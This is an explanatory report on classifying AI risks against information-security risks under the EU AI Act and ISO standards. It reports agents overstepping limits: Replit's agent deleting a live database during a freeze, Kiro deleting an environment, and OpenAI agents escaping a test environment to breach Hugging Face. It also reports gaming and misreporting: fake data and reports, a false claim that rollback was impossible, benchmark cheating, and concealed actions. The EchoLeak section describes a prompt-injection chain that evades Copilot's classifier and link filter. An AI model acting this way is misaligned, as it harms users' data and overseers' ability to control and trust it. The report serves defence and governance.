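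The Act separates robustness from cybersecurity by whether the cause of a problem is unintentional or deliberate. If a program ranks a job applicant wrongly because the scan of their CV is smudged, the error falls under Article 15(4), on robustness. If somebody altered the CV to cause the same error, it falls under Article 15(5), on cybersecurity. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both and call the second kind adversarial robustness. The Commission's expert group similarly put resilience to attack under "technical robustness" in its 2019 ethics guidelines, but the Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its 2021 proposal for the Act.

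The distinction between faults and attacks matters legally because the AI Act words its requirements for them differently. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attacks, and Article 15 requires organisational measures only for faults. Nolte and colleagues think the difference may be deliberate, since a provider has more control over its own errors than over other people's attacks. They also find a conflict with the EU's Cybersecurity Act, which covers both accidental and deliberate threats. A certificate under that law can count as proof of cybersecurity under the AI Act, even though the two laws use the word differently.

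Article 15 does not mention prompt injection by name. The nearest item on its list is the adversarial example. Suppose an applicant adds a line in white text to a CV, telling the program to rank it first. If the model follows that instruction, as language models do, the output is still a mistake when measured against the system's purpose, which is to rank people on merit. The applicant is also an unauthorised party in this respect, because being allowed to send a CV does not authorise them to direct the program.

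The general wording at the start of Article 15(5) is a stronger basis for covering prompt injection, since the hidden line plainly alters the output by exploiting a vulnerability. The list of attacks is also not exhaustive. Nolte and colleagues offer a useful test, under which a vulnerability is specific to AI if it would disappear when the model was replaced with a program that follows fixed rules. Prompt injection passes, because a program that only counted years of warehouse experience would ignore the white text. They also place jailbreaks, in which a user talks a model out of its safety limits, under cybersecurity, and prompt injection is closely related. It is therefore reasonably safe to treat prompt injection as covered.

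Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. The white-text email to the support agent works in the same way, but the article doesn't cover that agent, so the shop would have to look to data-protection law instead.

### What makes an incident serious

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- death, or serious harm to a person's health
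- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A security event counts only if it produces one of the listed results, and a harmful output can count without any security breach.

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. The deadlines on the European Commission's *Article 73* page run from when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The provider normally has 15 days, but only ten for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of the law that harms people in several member states. The report is due sooner if the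 provider has already established a link between the incident and the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The first report may be incomplete.

The European Commission had until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on reporting serious incidents. In late September it published a draft for consultation, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), with some passages still blank. The draft covers harm that a system causes indirectly, such as a patient's injury after a doctor relies on the system's misreading of a scan. It is narrower than the Act on rights. Article 3(49) doesn't require an infringement of rights to be serious, but the draft would limit reports to infringements that interfere significantly with rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes people by gender. The Commission's reason is that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action.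 The ranking program's unfair rejection of one woman would therefore probably not require a report, but a pattern of such rejections would.

If a house fire followed the heater advice, it could well count as serious harm to property. The shop still wouldn't have to report it under Article 73, because the support agent isn't a high-risk system.

The reporting duty in Article 73 is in force, but for the moment there are no systems to which it could apply. Its start date was 2 August 2026, according to *Article 73*, a page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site that tracks the law. But the Omnibus postponed the rules that make a system high-risk. Article 6, which defines the high-risk category, does not apply during the postponement, according to slides on the proposal from the Council of the EU.

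### One power cut under both regimes

A hypothetical incident shows how the separate reporting duties in cybersecurity law combine with Article 73. In January 2028, an electricity distributor uses an AI system bought from a software company to decide which districts lose power when demand exceeds supply. An intruder falsifies the demand readings, and the system cuts off 40,000 homes for nine hours. Engineers investigating the outage also find that the system has always ranked districts by a figure that closely tracks household income, so poor districts lose power first.

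The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law for essential services, defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of network services. The false readings and the power cut clearly meet this definition. The distributor must send an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of the notification. If it is a "critical entity" under a separate directive on resilience, it must also notify the authority responsible for resilience within 24 hours.

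Under the AI Act, a disruption of infrastructure must be irreversible. Power was restored after the power cut, so it does not qualify on that ground. The European Commission draft gives examples that would, including destroyed equipment that is hard to replace and the loss of essential records that nobody can reliably restore. A failure of data integrity or availability can become a serious AI incident if it causes such a loss.

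The ranking by income, however, closely resembles one of the draft's examples of a reportable infringement of rights, a load-shedding system that relies on a stand-in for income.

Article 73(9) then decides how much of the event needs a second report. For Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, only infringements of fundamental rights remain reportable under the AI Act. The result would look like this:

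| Part of the event | Law | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| False readings and power cut | NIS2 | The distributor | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report within a month |
| Power cut, if the distributor is a critical entity | Critical entities directive | The distributor | 24 hours |
| Ranking by income | AI Act | The software company | 15 days |
| A death caused by the power cut | AI Act, unless Article 73(9) removes the duty | The software company | 10 days |

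The last row is uncertain. The European Commission's draft applies the exemption to the whole electricity sector, but under Article 73(9) the exemption depends on whether the *provider* has equivalent duties. The provider here is a software company that may have none under NIS2, in which case it would have to report the death. Until the Commission settles the point, reporting is the cautious choice. The draft also leaves the overlap with breach notifications under data-protection law for later.

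The two regimes can conflict in the first few hours. A security team will want to patch the system at once, but Article 73(6) requires the provider to inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft mentions software updates and changed log files as possible alterations. Someone on the security team needs to know this before the power cut. The team also has no particular reason to look at how the system ranks districts, and could close its case without discovering the discrimination.

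### Systemic risk, a wider sense of the term

The Act has a separate set of rules for general-purpose models, such as the language model the shop built its agent on. The strictest rules, in Article 55, apply to models with "systemic risk". The Commission uses this term for very advanced models that could significantly affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, as Foo reported in *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and misuse. These duties fall on the shop's supplier. They began to apply in August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them.

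Providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document, to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- cyber offence, where a model makes large and sophisticated cyberattacks possible
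- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Unlike the high-risk category, these risks do not depend on a listed use. An ISO/IEC 27001 assessment covers attacks on an organisation's own information, whereas the third risk, cyber offence, concerns what the organisation's model could do to other people's information.

The EU GPAI Code of Practice is clearer than ISO/IEC 42001 about who is responsible for a risk. Signatories must allocate four responsibilities, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026): risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

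It also treats security breaches themselves as AI incidents. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, lists the two-, ten- and 15-day deadlines from Article 73, plus a five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model).

An incident in July 2026 tested these rules. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause five days later (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). For Hugging Face, this was an ordinary information-security incident except that the intruders were AI models. It was an AI risk for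 OpenAI because its own models had done the damage, whether or not any of OpenAI's information was affected.

It is not obvious that OpenAI had to report the breach to the Commission, because Article 55 duties begin once a model is on the market and OpenAI attributed the breach chiefly to a research model it had never released (TNW, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The breach also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been released, so an escape involving only unreleased models would be a harder case.

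OpenAI also filed a report after its agents took over a disused German wiki. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) finds that event hard to fit into Article 3(49), since nobody died, infrastructure kept running and there was no evident breach of rights or serious damage to property. He points out that the Code, unlike the Act, also has signatories consider "near misses" when they review their risks. This is sensible for any risk owner, because a near miss, such as an agent almost emptying the refund account, is as informative as an actual loss.

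The Commission is still gathering facts. By late November, it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Whether an ISO certificate shows compliance

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may still have most of this work to do, because ISO standards assess risk to an organisation and its objectives, while the Act protects the people whom a system affects. A well-run company can still sell a ranking program that discriminates against them. Dhiman adds that the Act sets requirements for each high-risk system and for the companies that build, sell and use it, whereas a certificate covers only the organisation's processes.

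Dhiman himself replies that a company can use one set of controls and evidence for both purposes, although he accepts that certification cannot replace legal conformity. A second reply is that the argument leaves out the compulsory impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001.

Both replies are right as far as the evidence goes. The shop could use the same tests of its ranking program in both files, but it can't reuse its decision to accept a risk. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it may accept some unfair rejections because the program saves money. Under Article 9, it has to defend the remaining risk as acceptable in terms of the applicants' rights, and an authority can reject that defence. If a company copies its ISO/IEC 42001 acceptance decisions into its Article 9 file, the file will look complete without showing that the remaining risk is acceptable on those terms.

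The Act itself provides for harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request. They give a provider a presumption of conformity once the Commission publishes their references in the EU's Official Journal. Data Protection Report (2026), a law blog, notes that the postponed deadlines give the standards committee time to finish them. The Commission originally asked for the standards by 30 April 2025, but in October 2026 Golpayegani and colleagues found that the full list was still unpublished. They used ISO/IEC standards instead, as many companies must be doing, and warned that the terms in the European standards may not fully match those in the Act either.

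On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the Official Journal reference for the first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, as the Spanish trade site Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard covers quality management for high-risk systems. It supports the Act's separate duty to have a quality management system, so following it doesn't settle whether a provider has met Article 9 or Article 15. CEN adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in March, but that didn't give it the same legal effect, which requires a reference in the Official Journal.

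The committees still drafting the standards will strongly influence what "appropriate" accuracy and "acceptable" risk mean in practice, since most providers will prefer following a standard to arguing with an authority. The drafting process has drawn complaints. In late November the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

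## Unsafe actions and the coding agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a customer's live database after he had repeatedly told it to change nothing. The agent belonged to Replit, an American company whose platform lets people build software in a web browser. This is probably the best-known example of an unsafe action, though there is a good argument that it was an ordinary information-security lapse.

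### Nine days with the agent

The customer was Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the business-software industry. He was trying out "vibe coding", in which a person describes an app in plain language and an agent writes the code. According to a Fast Company article quoted in the University of Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had asked for a front end (the screens that users see) for a database of business contacts. The Stack reported that the agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

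Lemkin described the project on X as he went along. On 16 July, his seventh day, he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, as quoted in Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again*. The next day he complained that the agent covered up bugs with fake data and reports, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

He ordered a freeze on all changes and, by SaaStr's own account, warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the database anyway, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

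When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had seen empty results from database queries, "panicked" and run commands without permission. At his request, it also rated the disaster 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. This "confession" is weak evidence, because a language model generates an account of its own conduct in the same way as any other text. A log of the commands would be much more useful. The Stack points out that Lemkin never posted his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, so outsiders cannot check how he worded the freeze. It also doubts that "production" is the right word for a pet project he had put together in a few days.

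The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier version. This was false, and SaaStr believes the company nearly lost its data as a result. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the records manually, while the Fast Company article credits Replit with the recovery.

The Stack was unsympathetic because Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. If so, the false answer was probably an ordinary model error, but it could still have made a temporary loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it and given up.

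### What Replit changed

Masad replied on 20 July in a post that NDTV reproduces. He wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

The most important change was to separate development databases, where programmers try things out, from production databases, which hold live data. Replit's apps had previously used a single database for both, as the company acknowledged in a blog post quoted by the news aggregator PulseAugur. SaaStr says it had never imagined that the two were the same. The agent now works on the development database by default.

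Replit also improved its restore function and built a planning mode, where a user can discuss the app with the agent without letting it change anything. The agent could consult the company's full documentation by 1 August, according to release notes from Replit (2025).

SaaStr welcomed most of this but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in the prompt, and nothing in the software stopped the agent from writing to the database.

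Later research supports the doubt. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With no warning, the models cheated in 33.0 per cent of runs, for instance by searching the internet for published solutions. The rate fell to 8.5 per cent under the strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, but four models cheated more with some warnings than with none. A typed instruction to freeze changes is therefore worth having, as long as nobody records it as a control that prevents them.

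### Why a security assessment can miss it

A conventional security assessment looks for ways someone could gain unauthorized access or abuse the access they have. In this case, the agent, not an intruder, ran the commands, using access that Replit's platform had given it. The commands were valid, and a developer might run them in routine work.

Most of the usual security checks would have passed. A permissions review compares each account's access with what was approved, and here the two matched. A vulnerability scan looks for known software flaws, and deleting records is a normal database function. Monitoring for unusual logins would have shown only the usual account.

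Security guidance covers accidents, so an assessor could have listed "a careless administrator deletes the database" as a risk. But the assessor would have estimated its likelihood from experience with human administrators, and few people would delete a whole database after being told eleven times to touch nothing. How often an AI agent does so depends on its model, and can change when the supplier replaces that model with a new version.

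A harmful action can also have no effect on information security. When the invented shop's support agent refunds every complaint in its queue, a security assessment misses it for the same reason it misses the drift towards refunds.

### The case for calling it a security failure

Lemkin's data did disappear, however, and he could not use his records when he needed them, which is a loss of availability. The American definition also treats improper destruction of information as a loss of integrity. Someone who asked only how the database could be lost would have had good reason to put the incident in the security register without considering what a language model is.

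The remedy also predates language models. Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 has controls for keeping development, test and production environments separate, and for maintaining and testing backups, which any competent team would have applied even then. SaaStr itself concludes that separate databases would have prevented the deletion. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester Research, told TechTarget that organisations should enforce the governance models that professional developers already know, and never rely on AI guardrails alone.

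This argument is right about the database. A security assessment of the connection between the agent and the live data would have found the problem, and an organisation that blamed the model but left the two databases joined would still be exposed to another deletion. But the argument covers only one consequence of the agent's behaviour. Separating the databases would not have stopped the fake reports that Lemkin had complained about the day before, and it would not help with an agent whose job requires it to act on live systems, such as one that pays refunds.

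It is also harder to say who owned the risk. Lemkin answered to the people whose details he held, but he could not have separated the databases because Replit's platform did not let him. Under ISO's definition, he was accountable for the risk but lacked the authority to manage it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists Replit as both developer and deployer, and lists Lemkin and the end users of SaaStr's database among those harmed. Lemkin could have kept his own copy of the data, or kept real contacts out of the app until he knew where it stored them. A customer in his position can own that part of the risk and should get the supplier to accept the rest in writing.

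### Amazon's Kiro agent and the December outage

The same disagreement is easier to examine in a dispute at Amazon, which built the agent, employed the engineers and ran the affected service. In mid-December 2025, a system used by Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers was down for 13 hours. On 20 February 2026 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to a Reuters summary of the report in The Standard, Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

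Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the incident to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, in one region. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company added that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand.

The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees said that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. They also said that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required. Hacker News carries these passages. Amazon did not deny in its statement that Kiro had carried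 out the deletion.

They differ over which fact should count as the cause, and that affects who has to do something about it:

| | If access was the cause | If the agent was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | A role allowed more than anyone intended | An agent deleted an environment when a smaller repair might have done |
| Likely risk owner | The head of the service, who controls access to it | Whoever decides which jobs an agent may do unattended |
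| Remedy | A narrower role and a second person's approval | Tests on realistic repairs, a different model, or fewer unattended jobs |
| What the remedy leaves open | Harm that the agent can do within its proper role | Harm by a person or another tool with the same excessive role |

Amazon's strongest point is that the role was too broad for any user. An engineer in a hurry could have deleted the same environment, and a better agent than Kiro would still have had the same role. The safeguard Amazon names, mandatory peer review for production access, fits this reading well.

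An error that could happen with any tool may still happen more often with some tools than with others. Suppose an engineer whose role grants too much access destroys an environment once in 10,000 repairs, and an agent with the same role does so once in 500. Over 1,000 repairs, the company should expect 0.1 such events if engineers do the work and two if the agent does. According to The Decoder, Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Error rates are the right thing to compare, but AWS never released its internal report on the cause, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, and Amazon has a commercial interest because it sells Kiro.

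Docker, which also has a commercial interest because its software isolates programs from one another, objects to the phrase "user error". It argues on its blog that giving an autonomous agent a human operator's permissions was a structural decision, not a user error like a typo. This seems right if the employees' account is accurate. Experienced engineers have broad permissions partly because colleagues expect them to hesitate before deleting anything important. An organisation that gives those permissions to an agent has no grounds for expecting the same hesitation.

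So the incident belongs in both the AI-risk and information-security registers. Amazon's remedy should come first because it works whatever the cause, but an organisation that stopped there would never find out how its agent behaves when its permissions are set correctly. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an AI tool, but Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false", so that outage can't settle the matter.

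### How often agents take improper actions

Individual incidents can't show how often agents take unsafe actions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its intended scope and took steps to conceal its actions or avoid detection. But nobody knows how many millions of tasks agents completed without incident over the same period, or how many failures went unreported.

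Controlled tests do measure how often agents act unsafely, mostly for a related behaviour called reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes this as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, an agent told to make a failing test pass might delete the test.

The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its benchmark tests 20 models in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks and averages the share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, and that cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store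 deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
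| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

By the figures Faisal quotes, the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so a buyer shouldn't read much into a difference of two or three points between scores. The gap between the top and bottom of the table, however, is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

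Even the best score needs care. If an agent has a probability *p* of acting improperly in each run, and the runs are independent, then:

probability of at least one improper action in *n* runs = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.8 per cent and 100 runs, the result is about 55 per cent. At 4.1 per cent, it is more than 98 per cent. These figures would apply to a real company only if its work resembled the test scenarios, and most of a support agent's emails probably give it less reason to cheat. Much of the cheating would also be harmless. But an agent that handles hundreds of tasks a day has many chances to go wrong, and its owner should plan for an occasional bad outcome.

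Measured rates of cheating can also be too low, because some cheating goes unnoticed. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to read each agent's reasoning and actions, and treats its results as lower bounds because the model may miss cases. Efroni notes that human inspectors can also be unreliable, and instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one.

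Developers may not check for cheating when they report benchmark scores. According to Kouremetis, Anthropic reported a pass rate of nearly 100 per cent on the security benchmark Cybench in the system card released with Claude Opus 4.6, but did not audit the runs for cheating. In his own baseline tests, 37.1 per cent of all passes involved cheating. A risk owner who reads a high score in a system card should therefore check whether anyone audited the runs.

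Cheating on a test can also do real damage. Faisal writes that in the Hugging Face break-in, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's automatic scorer.

### Narrow permissions

Every model in these tests took some improper actions, so the first control should limit what such an action can reach. The agent needs its own account instead of its operator's, with only the access its task requires, and the database or payment system should enforce the limits. With separate accounts, the logs also show which commands came from the agent and which from the engineer.

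Replit now has its agent read live data through a replica, a read-only copy that the platform keeps up to date. The agent can still investigate a customer's problem, although very recent changes may take a moment to appear. If the agent issues a command to delete everything, the live records are not affected.

The shop's agent has to write to a live system, so its limits need more thought. It already can't refund more than £200 at a time, but it could still refund 300 orders at £40 each, for a total of £12,000. A daily limit of £1,000 would prevent that. Limits on single actions are easy to set and look reassuring, which may be why people forget to limit the total.

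SaaStr recommends starting an agent with minimal permissions and widening them as it proves reliable. This is sensible as long as the company narrows them again when the supplier changes the model, because the new model has not yet proved reliable. Limiting permissions also reduces the damage if an attacker redirects the agent.

### Approval for steps that nobody can undo

When a task requires a destructive command, the software should hold the command until a person approves it. The software, rather than the model, should also decide which commands to hold, because a model that mistakes a deletion for a routine step will also skip the approval.

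The person approving a command needs to see its effect. People are probably less likely to click yes on "This will delete 1,206 records from the live database" than on "Apply database changes?" It is also better to ask rarely, because an engineer who approves 200 harmless steps a day will soon approve the harmful one in the same way. A second reviewer, as in Amazon's peer review, also helps because they are less likely to share the first person's assumptions.

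In September 2025, Replit (2025) introduced four levels of autonomy for its agent, from carrying out a list of tasks to planning entirely by itself. A setting like this helps users decide how much work to hand over, but it doesn't replace an approval step, because even a short list of tasks can include a deletion.

### Recovery that somebody has tested

Backups limit the damage when other controls fail, but only if the agent cannot delete them. A founder's post reproduced on FreeBSD Forums describes a later incident in which the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted a company's production database and all its volume-level backups. The deletion took one request to the hosting provider and nine seconds. No one watching the screen could have stepped in, so approval would have had to come before the request. At least one backup should also have been in an account the agent could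 not reach.

To test recovery, a company restores the data to a separate system, counts the records and times the process. The test also shows how much work the company would lose. Replit's rollback discards every change made after the chosen checkpoint, so if the last checkpoint was at 2 a.m. and the agent deletes the database at 5 p.m., the rollback also erases 15 hours of legitimate work. The recovery instructions should be somewhere people can find them without asking the agent. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's answer.

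A backup can't reverse refunds or emails. The shop can ask 300 customers to return money they were never owed, but only some of them will. For an agent that makes payments or writes to the public, preventing harm therefore depends almost entirely on the spending limit and the approval step.

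## Prompt injection and the email that could make Copilot leak data

Unlike the Replit agent's deletion of a database, prompt injection involves an attacker, but the attacker needs no password and only has to get the model to read some text. The best-known example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. In June 2025, researchers revealed that a single email could have made Copilot leak a company's data. Microsoft treated the flaw as a security vulnerability and fixed it, but nobody has fixed the underlying weakness, which is common to language models.

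### Why a model can't reliably tell instructions from data

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates how likely every possible next token is, given all the tokens so far:

P(next token | token 1, token 2, …, token *n*)

When the invented shop's support agent answers an email, its whole prompt is one such sequence. Developers can put markers around the email and train the model to favour the company's instructions over anything between the markers. This makes the model less likely to follow a command in the email. But the email still feeds into the same calculation as the instructions, and an attacker can keep rewording it until one version works.

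In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a much older kind of attack. He is a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity authority, and wrote the piece after noticing that many people with web security experience thought the two attacks were the same.

SQL is a language in which programs give commands to databases. Suppose the shop's website has a box where customers type an order number. If the program pastes their text straight into a command, someone can type SQL instead of a number and get the database to return every order. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the database a command with a blank in it, and sending the customer's text separately to fill the blank. The database never interprets that text as a command, whatever it contains.

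Language models have no equivalent of the blank, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never be preventable the way SQL injection is. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks a language model will always be confusable to some extent, so the people who deploy it should concentrate on making attacks less likely and less damaging.

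SQL injection is nearly 30 years old. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites had come to depend on SQL and few had protected themselves. A decade of breaches led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare. He expects a similar wave of attacks if companies build generative AI into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection, and this time there may be no equivalent of parameterised queries to stop it.

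### What EchoLeak could do

Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that researchers at the startup Aim Security spent about three months working out how Copilot operates. In the attack they found, someone sends the user an innocent-looking email with hidden instructions. Copilot scans the user's mail in the background, so the user doesn't need to click anything. It then follows the instructions, pulls sensitive data from internal files and conceals where the instructions came from.

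Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* reports that the attack could have taken anything in Copilot's context, the text available to the model. That included the whole chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched through Microsoft Graph, its connection to the user's mail and documents. Copilot's default settings left most customers at risk. An organisation could have told Copilot to ignore email from outside, but that would have made the assistant less useful.

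*EchoLeak*, a George Washington University case study by Reddy and Gujral, describes an attack that chained together several bypasses of Copilot's defenses. The attack evaded a classifier that Microsoft had built to detect prompt injection and got around a filter that removed links.

The software developer Simon Willison recognised a pattern he had already seen in a dozen products. Willison (2025) calls it the "lethal trifecta", in which a system can access private data, takes in text from strangers and can send information out. The shop's support agent meets all three conditions because it can look up customers, reads email from anyone and writes replies.

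Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to that month. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that the delay was at the very high end for a flaw like this. Finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining the problem to them took some of that time. Customers had nothing to install, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers.

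The flaw has a number, CVE-2025-32711, in the public catalogue that security teams use to keep track of vulnerabilities. The record reproduced by GCVE (2025) contains two severity scores out of ten. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3, which is critical, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, which is high. Both rated it equally easy to exploit, at 3.9 points, and disagreed about the impact:

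- The national database gave 3.6 points for impact, counting only a loss of confidentiality. The sum is 3.6 + 3.9 = 7.5.
- Microsoft gave 4.7 points because it also counted a small loss of integrity, and it judged that the damage spread beyond the component with the flaw. The scoring formula adds 8 per cent for that, so 1.08 × (4.7 + 3.9) ≈ 9.3.

The vendor gave the higher score, which is reassuring. The term "integrity" is often used confusingly, and it is here too. Aim claims a "complete compromise of Copilot data integrity" on its page but then describes a leak, which is a loss of confidentiality.

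Researchers demonstrated the EchoLeak vulnerability, but no one is known to have been harmed by it. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, and three days after publication the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. Most of this evidence comes from Microsoft, since outsiders can't inspect the logs of a service it hosts, and a victim might not have noticed an attack that hid its source. However, nothing contradicts Microsoft's account.

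### The case for calling it a security risk

EchoLeak fits the definitions in ISO's security guidance just as the shop's white-text email does, and it also results in a loss of confidentiality. To identify the risk, an assessor using ISO/IEC 27001 would only have to ask how a company's documents could reach a stranger. Microsoft also catalogued the flaw conventionally, as a type of injection, the family that includes SQL injection.

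The defences are also largely ordinary security work. An attack that chains several bypasses needs every step to succeed, so a defender can stop it by blocking any one of them. Some steps, such as the handling of links, involve software that would be there without a language model, and a security team can tighten that software without understanding how the model produces its output.

### The case for calling it an AI risk

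The catalogue describes injection as a failure to neutralise "special elements" before passing text to another component. In SQL, these include quotation marks, which a program can find and neutralise. This part of the description fits prompt injection poorly because an English sentence has no special elements. "Please send the list to accounts" could be a harmless part of a customer's story or the whole attack, depending on what the model does with it. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because attackers have endless ways to rephrase them.

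Attackers can still look for other routes after EchoLeak is patched. Aim warns that any application built on a language model may be vulnerable if it accepts text from untrusted sources. Aim has an interest in saying so because it sells protection against such attacks, but the NCSC, which has no such commercial interest, reaches much the same conclusion. Gruss blames the way agents handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". He thinks a lasting fix would require redesigning either the models or the applications around them.

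However, a risk that can't be patched can still be an information-security risk. Some employees will always fall for a convincing phishing email, but every competent security register includes phishing, and companies limit the damage with training, filters and restrictions on what one stolen password can open. Prompt injection belongs in the register for the same reason.

The AI argument does show that the risk remains after the patch. A vulnerability ticket usually closes when the vendor ships a fix, but strangers can still write to the company's Copilot assistant. Somebody has to decide whether a language model with access to private data should also read text from strangers. A security analyst can advise on this but rarely has the authority to withdraw a tool that the whole company uses. The attack and its controls should therefore go in the security register, while the decision to combine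 private data with strangers' text should go in the AI register. Each entry should have a named owner.

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) puts prompt injection under "Misuse", together with deepfakes, disinformation and employees' unauthorised use of AI tools. It puts other inputs designed to mislead a model in a separate category. Misuse made up 61 per cent of the 133 incidents in its sample, but that figure doesn't help someone decide how to protect an email agent, because a hijacked assistant and a deepfake of a politician need different controls.

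### How Google, OpenAI and Microsoft draw the line

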